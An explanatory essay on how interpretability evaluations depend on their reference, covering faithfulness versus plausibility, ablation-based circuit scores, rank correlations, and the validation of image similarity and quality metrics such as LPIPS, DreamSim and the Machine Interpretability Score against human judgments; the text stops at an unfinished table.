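# How the choice of reference metric shapes what interpretability evaluations count as correct

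## What an interpretability evaluation compares an explanation with

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks compute and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, so people design the procedure but do not decide what the model learns from it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes.

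Researchers evaluate an explanation of a model by scoring it against a reference, which can be a person's opinion, a formula, an experiment on the model, or an answer that someone built in beforehand. Choosing a different reference can change the verdict on the same explanation.

The most familiar kind of explanation is a heatmap. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "bird". An attribution method scores each pixel by its importance to that output, and colouring the pixels by score gives a heatmap that fits over the photograph. If the beak and wing are bright and the branch behind them is dark, the explanation is that the classifier relied on the beak and wing and made little use of the branch.

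One kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a given task. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. Given the sequence A B C A B, many predict C because C followed B earlier. Barez and colleagues describe the circuit behind this behaviour in a small two-layer model. It consists of two kinds of attention head, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to locate the earlier C and raise the probability that the model predicts C next.

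Researchers also describe single neurons in words. A neuron is a number inside the network that changes with the input. If nearly all the photographs that produce its highest values show borzois, a long-nosed Russian breed of hound, a researcher may label it a "borzoi detector". This label implies that, in photographs not yet tested, the neuron should be high for borzois and low for similar-looking things such as greyhounds and white rugs.

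### The missing answer key

A bird classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because people can label which photographs show birds. There are no such labels for its explanations. To produce the correct heatmap, someone would already have to know which pixels the classifier relied on, which would make the heatmap unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece on models that process language, and conclude that human annotators cannot supply the correct explanations.

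Anyone with a model's weights can produce an exact record of every multiplication behind a prediction, but readers need a much shorter account in terms they can follow. In that sense, the model's decision process is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts it. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

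Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found no consensus on what counts as an explanation, so it is unclear what an answer key for explanations would contain. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations should achieve.

Even for a simple linear model, the correct explanation of a prediction depends on the question being asked. Suppose a model's output is 0.7 times its first input plus 0.3 times its second. If the inputs are 0 and 10, the output is 3. A one-unit change in the first input would affect the output more, but the second input supplied all of the 3. Some benchmarks take a linear model's coefficients, here 0.7 and 0.3, as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations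 without Ground Truth*, object that this rewards giving the same explanation for every input, when the purpose was to explain individual predictions.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions and that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers. There are exceptions, because some answers are plainly false once the question is fixed. For example, if the question is where the 3 came from, it is false to say that the second number contributed nothing.

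### Faithfulness and plausibility

A "good explanation" can mean a faithful one or a plausible one. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. To show why confusing the two is dangerous, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will be confident but wrong about why the model made the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

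An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The users' success shows that the explanations are useful but gives no evidence about whether they are faithful.

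Inspection by eye can also mislead when a heatmap looks wrong. Suppose the heatmap for the bird photograph highlights the sky. The attribution method may be faulty, or it may work well and the classifier may really recognise birds by the sky behind them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a person looking at the heatmap cannot tell these cases apart, and that a reassuring heatmap that highlights the beak is just as ambiguous, because a bad method may produce a sensible heatmap for a bad model.

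Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and on some inputs the omissions will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think no method is likely to be strictly faithful, and they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

### Four kinds of reference

Some evaluations compare an explanation with **human judgment**. People can rate explanations, or they can mark the part of an image that ought to matter so that the evaluator can check whether the heatmap highlights it. Both procedures measure plausibility. Rawal and colleagues object that the marked region stays the same whichever model is under study, even if the model never used it. A third procedure asks people to predict the model's output from the input, with and without the explanation, and measures how much the explanation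 raises their accuracy. This test is closer to faithfulness because the predictions are checked against the model's actual output, although the result still depends on what the participants can understand.

A **similarity metric** is a formula that gives a number for how alike two things are, such as two images or two sentences. Evaluators use these metrics instead of human judges because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. A perceptual metric, for instance, estimates how similar two images look to a person. When an evaluator treats a metric's output as the correct answer, or derives the correct answer from it, the metric becomes a reference metric. Any difference between the metric and the human judgment it replaces then carries over into every score based on it.

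**An intervention** changes the input or the model and records the effect on the output. If a heatmap is faithful, deleting the pixels it marks as important should change the classifier's output a lot, and deleting the others should change it little. Circuits are tested by ablation, which replaces internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) with zeros, an average, or values from another input. Barez and colleagues define two scores based on ablation. Necessity is the share of the model's performance lost by ablating the circuit, and sufficiency is the share that remains after ablating everything else. If a model is right 90% of the time and its accuracy falls to 18% without the circuit, necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If the circuit alone reaches 72%, sufficiency is 72/90, also 0.8.

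Interventions have a strong claim to measure faithfulness because the result depends on how the model behaves, not on what anyone expects. But a deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, and a photograph with a grey hole in it may be unlike anything in the training data. Rawal and colleagues also object that many attribution methods themselves perturb inputs and measure the effect. An evaluation that does much the same may favour methods that share its assumptions, whether or not their explanations are better.

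**A planted answer** is an explanation known in advance because a designer built the data or the model to have it. For example, one could train a classifier on photographs whose labels depend only on the colour of a small square in the corner, and give full marks to heatmaps that highlight the square. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, warn that even when the designer knows which features determine the labels, the trained model may reach its decisions differently. Writing the weights by hand avoids this problem, but a hand-built model may not resemble the trained ones that people want to understand.

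Each of these families has many variants. Dembinsky and colleagues collected metrics from 362 publications, leaving out evaluations with human participants, and still had 41 groups after merging metrics that work alike.

### How a conclusion can depend on the reference

Suppose an evaluator scores three attribution methods against one reference and gets 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, then scores them against another and gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking is the same, so an evaluator who only wants the best of the three can ignore the difference. But the difference matters for a claim that an explanation accounts for 90% of a model's behaviour, because that figure depends on the reference as much as on the explanation.

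If the second reference instead gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the first two methods change places. This is a rank reversal, and it does more damage because the method people adopt now depends on the choice of reference. If both references are meant to measure the same property, either at least one of them ranks the two methods in the wrong order, or the difference between the methods is too small to measure.

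Sometimes, though, the two references measure different things and neither is wrong. For example, a lender's model might use an applicant's income and ignore the applicant's rent, in a population where rent rises in exact step with income. An evaluator can get a reference value for the importance of rent by swapping in somebody else's rent while holding income fixed. The output does not change, so rent gets zero. The evaluator can instead measure how much a person who learns the rent can infer about the output. That person can infer the output exactly, because the rent reveals the income. The Shapley rule, which averages each feature's contribution over every order in which somebody might learn the features, then gives income and rent half the credit each.

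In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice in their title should depend on the application, and find that a different option works better in each of their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery. This seems right, since a rejected applicant wants to know which inputs the lender's model used, while a biologist may care more about which measurements carry information about a disease. The two calculations agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, so more data will not make them agree.

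This suggests that we can tell a rank reversal from a change of question by asking whether the two references could still disagree if both worked perfectly. Two noisy estimates of the same quantity would converge, but the zero and the half would not. The test needs a clear statement of what each reference is supposed to measure, because without one, any embarrassing result can be explained away by saying that the references measure different things. Such statements are often missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that common faithfulness tests check different requirements, so a method can pass some and fail others, with no agreement on whether it is faithful.

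### Rank correlation

Researchers usually use a rank correlation to summarise how well two references agree. It is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two scores order the same items. Kendall's tau, a common version, is the share of all item pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

Kendall's tau between two rankings doesn't show whether they agree on the best method. Suppose one reference ranks four methods A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, C, D. They disagree on only one of the six pairs, AB, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, which is fairly high even though the best method has changed. The order A, B, D, C has the same tau with the original, but A is still first. In the order A, D, C, B, three of the six pairs are reversed, so tau is 0 even though A is still first.

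Tau cannot show whether two references recommend the same method, because it gives the top and bottom of a ranking equal importance. *Ranking evaluation metrics from a group-theoretic perspective* (2024) also finds this drawback in Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation. Weighted versions can give the top more importance. In an example from *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026), the weights halve from one position to the next, and swapping the first two of four items gives a distance of 1/4. By the same arithmetic, swapping the last two gives 1/64. A high tau can also arise by chance when the list is short. Of the 24 possible orders of four items, four have a tau of 0.67 or more with any given order, so a random order reaches that level one time in six.

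### Sensitivity analysis and meta-evaluation

Medical statisticians use sensitivity analysis to check how far a result depends on the way the data were analysed. They change an assumption, repeat the analysis, and see whether the conclusion holds. *A tutorial on sensitivity analyses in clinical trials* describes this as a "what if" question about inputs and assumptions. Morris, Kahan and White (2014), in *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials*, set three conditions. The new analysis must address the same question as the original, it must be able to give a different answer, and there must be real doubt about which answer to believe. They illustrate a failure of the first condition with a trial that invited men to an abdominal scan, which a fifth of those invited declined. The effect of an invitation and the effect of a scan on men who would accept one are different quantities,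 so a difference between them should not reduce confidence in either. In interpretability, replacing deleted pixels with a blur instead of grey can be a sensitivity analysis, provided that both are reasonable ways to remove the same information. Replacing the deletion test with human ratings changes the question. The second condition matters because two references built on identical assumptions will agree however bad those assumptions are, so their agreement should not be reassuring.

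Hedström and colleagues define meta-evaluation as "the process of evaluating the evaluation method". This is hard, they explain, because a score can't be verified directly when the explanation it is computed from can't be verified. Researchers can still test whether the score is reliable. Hedström and colleagues propose that it should stay nearly the same under small disturbances to the input or the model that leave the prediction unchanged, and should change clearly under disruptive ones, such as randomising the model. A score that passes these checks may still measure the wrong thing. To check what it measures, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is better. That again means planting answers, and results on such cases may not carry over to models that weren't built to have a known answer.

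## Image similarity metrics and how they are tested against human judgment

An image similarity metric is easier to check than most references because people can look at a photograph and two altered copies and say which copy is closer to the original. They can't tell by looking whether a heatmap is faithful. Image processing researchers have been checking their metrics against human judgment for more than twenty years. Interpretability researchers have since borrowed these metrics, for example in the Machine Interpretability Score, which rates how understandable a network's features are, and in attempts to trace a generated image to its training data.

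### How the metrics compute similarity

The simplest metric is pixel error. For two images x and y with N pixel values each, it is the average squared difference:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Papers often report the same information as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a logarithmic scale on which a higher number means a smaller error.

Pixel error ignores how the differences are arranged. Suppose one copy of a photograph is 20 levels lighter everywhere, on a scale from 0 to 255, and in another each pixel is randomly 20 levels lighter or darker. The pixel error is 400 for both, although the lighter copy looks almost unchanged and the other looks grainy. Blur is also a well-known failure case, because it changes the appearance a lot but the pixel values only a little (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual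 Metric*).

SSIM, the structural similarity index, which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. It uses the mean μ and variance σ² of each window and the covariance σ_xy, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

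The left factor compares brightness, and the right one contrast and structure. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. The score for the whole image is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1. In a window with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the lighter copy from the example scores 0.98 and the grainy copy 0.82, even though both have the same pixel error.

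LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares the activations that the two images produce in a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs. At each of several layers, the activations form a grid with a list of numbers at every position, one number per channel. LPIPS rescales each list to length one, subtracts the list for one image from the list for the other, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the squares. It then averages over the grid and sums over the layers. With ŷ for the rescaled lists, w for the channel weights and P for the number of grid positions in layer l, the distance is

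$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat y_{l,p}-\hat y_{0,l,p})\right\|^2$$

In the standard version, only the weights w are fitted to human judgments, and the network itself is unchanged. The VGG network has 1,472 of these weights.

DISTS, by Keyan Ding and colleagues, also starts from the activations of a classifier, but it compares statistics of each channel taken over the whole image. It treats similar channel averages as similar texture, and high covariance between the two images' activations as similar structure. Because averages don't depend on position, two patches of grass can get a high texture score even when their blades are in different places.

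*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compares whole images. It passes each image through three large vision models and joins the three resulting lists of numbers into one. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Fu, Tamir and colleagues adjusted less than 1% of the models' parameters so that these distances would match human choices.

LPIPS and similar metrics are built on classifiers, which learn to ignore changes that don't affect an image's category, such as a shift in position or a different texture. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, object that LPIPS inherits this insensitivity in ways that nobody has mapped. They suspect that such metrics partly measure whether two images have similar content, when they are meant to measure how different the images look.

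### Scoring a metric by forced choice

In a two-alternative forced choice test, people see an original image and two altered versions and pick the version closer to the original. The metric picks the version with the smaller distance from the original. Zhang and colleagues give it credit equal to the share of judges who made the same choice. If four of five judges pick A, a metric that picks A earns 0.8 and one that picks B earns 0.2. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) gives a version of the formula in which a tie earns 0.5. The metric's score is its average credit over all the image triplets, so random guessing scores 50%.

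When judges prefer A to B by four to one, a metric can score at most 0.8 on that comparison. The noise ceiling is the average of these maximum scores over the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues compare their metrics with a lower figure, the average score of a single judge. A judge drawn at random picks A with probability 0.8 and scores 0.8, or picks B with probability 0.2 and scores 0.2, so the expected score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This human score averaged 73.9% on their test images, but it is not a ceiling, because a metric can exceed it by always choosing the majority's answer.

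*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes such a figure as the average probability that two randomly chosen subjects agree. With just five judges, this is accurate only if the same judge can be drawn twice. If four judges chose A and one chose B, two different judges agree in 6 of the 10 possible pairs, or 60% of the time, whereas the formula gives 68%. If all five judges chose at random, the formula would still give 60% on average, although no metric could be expected to match their choices more than 50% of the time.

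With five judges, a fifth of the draws pair a judge with himself or herself, and those always agree. Excluding them lowers the agreement rate from 73.9% to about 67%, which is how often two different people agreed. The three classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, before any fitting to human judgments, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, against 63.2% for pixel error and 63.1% for SSIM. So the networks predicted a person's choice about as well as another person's choice would have, which is a better result than the comparison with 73.9% suggests.

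Forced-choice scoring also discards information. A metric that puts the two versions at distances 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same credit as one that puts them at 0.1 and 0.9, even if the judges were evenly split. One could train a small network to predict the share of votes from a metric's distances, as Zhang and colleagues did when fitting LPIPS. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) points out that a fair comparison would then need a separate network for every metric, and proposes modeling the vote counts directly instead.

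A more basic worry is that "closer" has several meanings. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The answer depends partly on whether a person takes the question to be about colour or shape. To limit this problem, they used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, which contain little recognisable content. They also ran a second test that had correct answers, in which people saw an original and an altered patch for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Metrics that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.928, so the forced-choice results probably don't just reflect how people interpreted the question.

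Fu and colleagues generated 100,000 triplets of images, each showing the same category of thing with differences in pose, layout, colour or number. To remove ambiguous cases, they dropped every triplet on which the judges were not unanimous over ten rounds of judging, which left 20,019. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of the triplets held back for testing, compared with 90.8% for the same three vision models combined without the adjustment. The filtering puts the noise ceiling at 100%, so the 96.2% is not comparable with the scores around 68% on Zhang and colleagues' patches. It also doesn't measure how well DreamSim agrees with people on the kind of triplet that was removed. Evaluators who use DreamSim as a reference metric will meet such cases, because nobody removes the ambiguous images beforehand.

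### Testing metrics where they disagree

Many pairs in a typical test set are easy because one version of the image is badly damaged and the other only slightly. Any sensible metric gets these right, so good and mediocre metrics get similar average scores. In 2008, Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed maximum differentiation, a method that deliberately constructs hard cases.

To compare metrics A and B, a computer adjusts the pixels of a distorted photograph in two separate runs, once to make B's score as good as possible and once to make it as bad as possible, while holding A's score fixed. The two resulting images have the same score under A and scores as far apart as possible under B. People then look at them. If one is clearly worse, A fails to capture a visible difference. If they look equally good, B is sensitive to something that people don't notice or don't mind. The procedure then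 runs again with A and B swapped.

A few such pairs can test a metric better than thousands of ordinary ones. If A is supposed to track how different images look, a single pair with equal scores and an obvious difference in quality shows that it doesn't, and a database may contain no such pair. However, the optimised images may be unlike any the metric will be used on in practice. A later version by Kede Ma and colleagues, called gMAD, avoids this by searching a collection of existing images for the pairs on which the metrics disagree most.

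*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, October 2026) introduced the Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD), which compares images by their activations in an early layer of a vision model. It uses only the directions in which a small change would most affect the model's final output. These directions are computed from the model without human judgments, although Saini and colleagues did use human ratings to choose among 245 settings. On 387,603 pairs of distorted images for which people's ratings clearly differed, JLD agreed with people 93.3% of the time and DISTS 93.0%, compared with 82.9% for LPIPS, 81.2% for pixel error and 78.4% for SSIM.

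By this measure JLD and DISTS are practically tied. Ten people then judged 40 trials that Saini and colleagues had selected because metrics disagreed on them. JLD matched the majority on 24 of 28 decided trials, while DISTS matched it on 14 of 26.

The breakdown of these results favours JLD less convincingly than the overall result suggests. Sixteen of the trials used images that already had human ratings, and on these JLD was right 12 times and DISTS 4 times. On the remaining trials, JLD was right 12 out of 12 times and DISTS 10 out of 10, so the whole difference comes from those 16 trials. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. Saini and colleagues also ran a gMAD comparison at nine levels of image quality, and each metric exposed a clear failure of the other at six of the nine.

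The gMAD comparison showed how each metric fails. JLD penalises a displaced patch of the image too heavily, and DISTS penalises strong sharpening only as much as light noise. Knowing this helps someone choose between the two for a particular purpose, whereas the difference between 93.3% and 93.0% does not. The 14 out of 26 result is not an estimate of how often DISTS fails in ordinary use, because the trials were chosen to be difficult.

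### Rankings that change with the images

Saini and colleagues also report how closely each metric's scores follow human ratings on several public databases, measured by Spearman rank correlation. TID2013 and KADID-10k contain photographs with blur, noise, compression and similar damage. PIPAL also includes the output of programs that restore or generate images. VSI is a hand-designed metric that gives more weight to eye-catching regions.

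| Metric | TID2013 | KADID-10k | PIPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (PSNR) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.255 |
| SSIM | 0.627 | 0.621 | 0.363 |
| VSI | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.450 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 0.670 | 0.724 | 0.612 |
| DISTS | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.704 |
| DreamSim | 0.812 | 0.851 | 0.759 |
| JLD | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.624 |

A different metric scores highest in each column. VSI is the best of the seven on TID2013 but falls far behind LPIPS on PIPAL, where DreamSim leads. Pixel error scores higher than SSIM on the first two databases and lower on the third. These are true rank reversals, because people were judging much the same thing each time and only the images differed. Some of the scores also reflect earlier exposure to the database, because Ding and colleagues used KADID-10k to train DISTS.

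Image size can affect how closely a metric agrees with human ratings. Saini and colleagues enlarged the TID2013 images from 256 to 512 pixels on the short side and compared the metrics with the same human ratings at both sizes. The correlation fell from 0.815 to 0.717 for DISTS and from 0.757 to 0.661 for LPIPS, but hardly changed for VSI.

Fitting a metric to more human judgments helps mainly on judgments of the same kind. When Zhang and colleagues fitted only the channel weights of LPIPS to choices about artificial distortions, its agreement with people also rose slightly on the output of real image-processing programs. Fitting the whole network improved agreement on the distortions but reduced it on the real programs. In the THINGS dataset, people pick the odd one out of three objects, judging what kind of thing each object is rather than how it looks. Fu and colleagues' adjustments to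 their vision models improved agreement on Zhang and colleagues' image patches but reduced it on THINGS.

*CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings from twenty people who tried to recreate target images by rewording prompts to an image generator, then ranked their own attempts by similarity to the target. Earlier work had found that standard metrics matched such rankings only moderately well. Refitting a few of the weights in LPIPS to these people's rankings improved the match.

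General findings about metrics can also fail to hold in later studies. Zhang and colleagues concluded that network features that are better for classification also predict human similarity judgments better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* cites later work in which the correlation was sometimes negative, meaning that more accurate classifiers made worse perceptual metrics.

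### Seventy-three metrics underwater

The broadest recent test of transfer comes from underwater photography. Underwater photographs lose red light and contrast, and many programs try to restore them. There is no clean original to compare the results with, so researchers use metrics that score the quality of a single image. These are not similarity metrics, but researchers also validate them against human judgment. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma, November 2026) checked 73 of them against five sets of human judgments. Four were published collections of ratings, covering 12,360 images. The fifth came from a new forced-choice study in which 20 people made 1,920 choices between a raw photograph and an edited version.

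Cohen's kappa was the measure of agreement, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people in the new study typically reached 0.41. No metric reached that level on all five sets, and the best, a general vision-language model called Q-Align, fell to 0.23 on its worst set. The 0.41 is a rough yardstick and not a noise ceiling, because it comes from one small study at one university, and a metric called VisualQuality-R1 reached 0.44 on that study alone.

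Five of the metrics that Singh and colleagues tested had been trained on one of the published collections. Their kappa was between 0.60 and 0.92 on that collection, but never exceeded 0.31 on data from other laboratories. Removing the photographs that appeared in both the training and the test collections changed kappa by at most 0.02, so the metrics had not simply memorised particular scenes. They had apparently learned what one laboratory's images and raters were like. The metrics would have looked excellent if their developers had reported agreement only on the collection used for training.

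The widely used metric UCIQE did worse still. It adds up the spread of colours, the contrast and the saturation of an image, so a program can raise its score by exaggerating all three. On three of the four published collections its kappa was below zero, meaning that it agreed with people less often than would be expected by chance. When Singh and colleagues saturated, sharpened and boosted the contrast of photographs twenty times over, only 1% of votes favoured the results over the raw photographs, but UCIQE scored the processed version higher in every case. The public UCIQE code and the version that Singh and colleagues wrote differed in kappa by as much as 0.16 on the same collection.

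More accurate metrics are also easy to manipulate. For five of them, Singh and colleagues changed the pixel values of raw photographs by at most 2 levels out of 255 to raise the metric's score. In all 150 scenes, the altered photograph outscored the enhancement that people had liked best. This is a serious problem for anyone who optimises images against a metric and then judges them with the same metric. The problem also applies to images optimised to excite a neuron, a common tool in interpretability, because few validation sets contain anything like them.

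### Measures of human likeness and of saliency maps

The same difficulties appear when researchers compare whole vision models with people. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) collects 69 measures of how closely a model resembles human or other primate vision. Some compare the model's activations with brain recordings, and others compare its mistakes with people's. Across the 80 models with a complete set of scores, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

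Another measure compares a model's attention map, which highlights the parts of the image the model responds to, with maps collected from people. This is close to a common way of evaluating heatmaps. Across 42 models, the measure did not correlate significantly with any other, so a model whose maps resemble human ones is not reliably more human-like in its mistakes or its activations.

Ahlert and colleagues conclude that resemblance to human vision has several separate dimensions, provided that the measures are sound. That condition matters because a faulty measure would also correlate poorly with the others. But measures based on brain recordings and on classification errors could correlate poorly even if both were perfect, so low correlations alone are no reason to reject either.

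Averaging the measures into one score doesn't remove the problem. Brain-Score, the benchmark that supplied most of the data, averaged a neural score and a behavioural score. Because the behavioural scores varied more, they dominated the average, and the top two models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged the models' ranks instead of their scores, the new ranking correlated at just 0.47 with the old one.

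*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2018) used human judgments to test formulas for comparing saliency maps. These maps are predictions of where people will look in a photograph, not explanations of a model, though some of the formulas, such as the correlation coefficient, are also used on heatmaps. Seven methods each produced a map for each of 400 photographs, which gave 21 pairs of maps per photograph and 8,400 pairs in all. Sixteen people saw every pair beside a map of where viewers had looked and chose the map more similar to it.

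Of ten standard formulas, the best matched people's choices on 72.8% of the pairs, with more weight given to pairs on which people agreed most. This formula was a version of the area under the ROC curve that corrects for people's tendency to look at the centre of a picture. The worst, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, scored 42.9%, which is below chance. A network that Xia and colleagues trained on the human choices reached 88.8% on new photographs, compared with 71.6% for the best formula.

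Xia and colleagues do not dismiss the low-scoring formulas. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well one probability distribution approximates another, which may be what someone forecasting eye movements needs. The participants instead judged how alike two pictures of the distributions looked, which can depend on how the pictures are drawn. An earlier version of the study showed the maps in rainbow colours, without the photograph. The new version added the photograph. It also switched to a greyscale that made faint regions visible, because distances between rainbow colours poorly match the differences people perceive.

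A successful validation therefore justifies using a metric on images like the ones tested, for the judgment the participants were asked to make. Suppose an evaluator wants to use DreamSim to decide whether two computer-optimised images of a neuron's preferred input show the same thing. DreamSim's 96.2% comes from realistic pictures on which everyone agreed, so it is weak evidence here. The evaluator would do better to collect a few hundred forced choices on the optimised images, including pairs on which DreamSim and another metric disagree. Having several judges make each choice would allow the evaluator to estimate the noise ceiling.

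## Scoring how understandable visual features are

A vision model contains thousands of units, each a single number inside the network, such as the output of a neuron or the average of a channel over the whole image. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit sometimes have an obvious theme, as with the borzoi detector, and sometimes seem to have nothing in common. Anyone claiming that one unit or model is easier to understand than another has to turn such impressions into a score.

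### Asking people to predict a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a forced-choice task to measure how understandable visual features are. In the full version, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit more. The correct answer comes from running both photographs through the model, so the task tests whether participants can predict the unit's response rather than whether an explanation seems plausible to them.

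The first experiment tested ten people on units from GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were photographs, and 82% when the references were synthetic images that a computer had optimised to excite the unit. Without references, they were close to chance. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline for the synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again led to more correct choices than synthetic images, and participants with experience of neural networks did no better than laypeople.

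These percentages are close to an upper limit on how much the images help, because the query photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. Accuracy also depended on the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, it was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task online for nine models, with about 30 people judging each of 767 units. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and no newer model beat GoogLeNet.

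For two of the models, they then used slightly less extreme query photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. A unit's score on the easy version also poorly predicted how much its score would fall. The 80% therefore measures how well people can predict a unit's most extreme responses, and a ranking of units by that score may not hold for their milder responses to most images.

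### Replacing the person with DreamSim

The experiments on nine models cost at least $12,000 and covered only a small sample of each model's units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which replaces the human participants with DreamSim.

Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating references and E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones. For a query photograph q, the first step is to average its DreamSim similarity f to the images in each set:

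$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E}f(q,e)$$

The second step is to measure how much closer the photograph is to the strongly activating set than to the other:

$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

The calculation does this for both query photographs, the strongly activating q⁺ and the weakly activating q⁻, and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

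The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs of photographs. The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from one half. It is the only number Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units people had judged.

The reported α of 0.16 cannot be a multiplier. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above 0.66, and some units score 0.99. The value makes sense if the calculation divides by it. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating set and 0.30 to the weakly activating set, and q⁻ has 0.32 and 0.42. The differences are 0.20 and −0.10, which are 0.30 apart. Dividing 0.30 by 0.16 gives 1.875, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a probability of 0.87.

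The score agreed well with the human answers from 2023. The rank correlation was 0.94 across models, and both the rank and Pearson correlations were 0.80 across single units. Even a perfect metric would fall short of 1 here, because each human score rests on only about 30 answers. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, a sample of 30 answers will typically be off by 7 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this sampling error and put the noise ceiling for the Pearson correlation at 0.82, so a better metric than DreamSim could raise that correlation almost no further on these data.

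They also tested predictions made in advance. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units that no one had judged yet in GoogLeNet, and did the same in ResNet-50, another widely used classifier. The 236 people who did the task were more accurate on the high-scoring units than earlier participants had been on randomly chosen ones, and less accurate on the low-scoring units. This is good evidence that the score identifies the clearest and the most confusing units, but weaker evidence about the order of the units in between, because the two groups' average scores were far apart, at 0.99 and about 0.6.

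### Swapping DreamSim for another metric

In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores using LPIPS and DISTS.

| Metric | Rank correlation with people, over models | Over single units |
|---|---|---|
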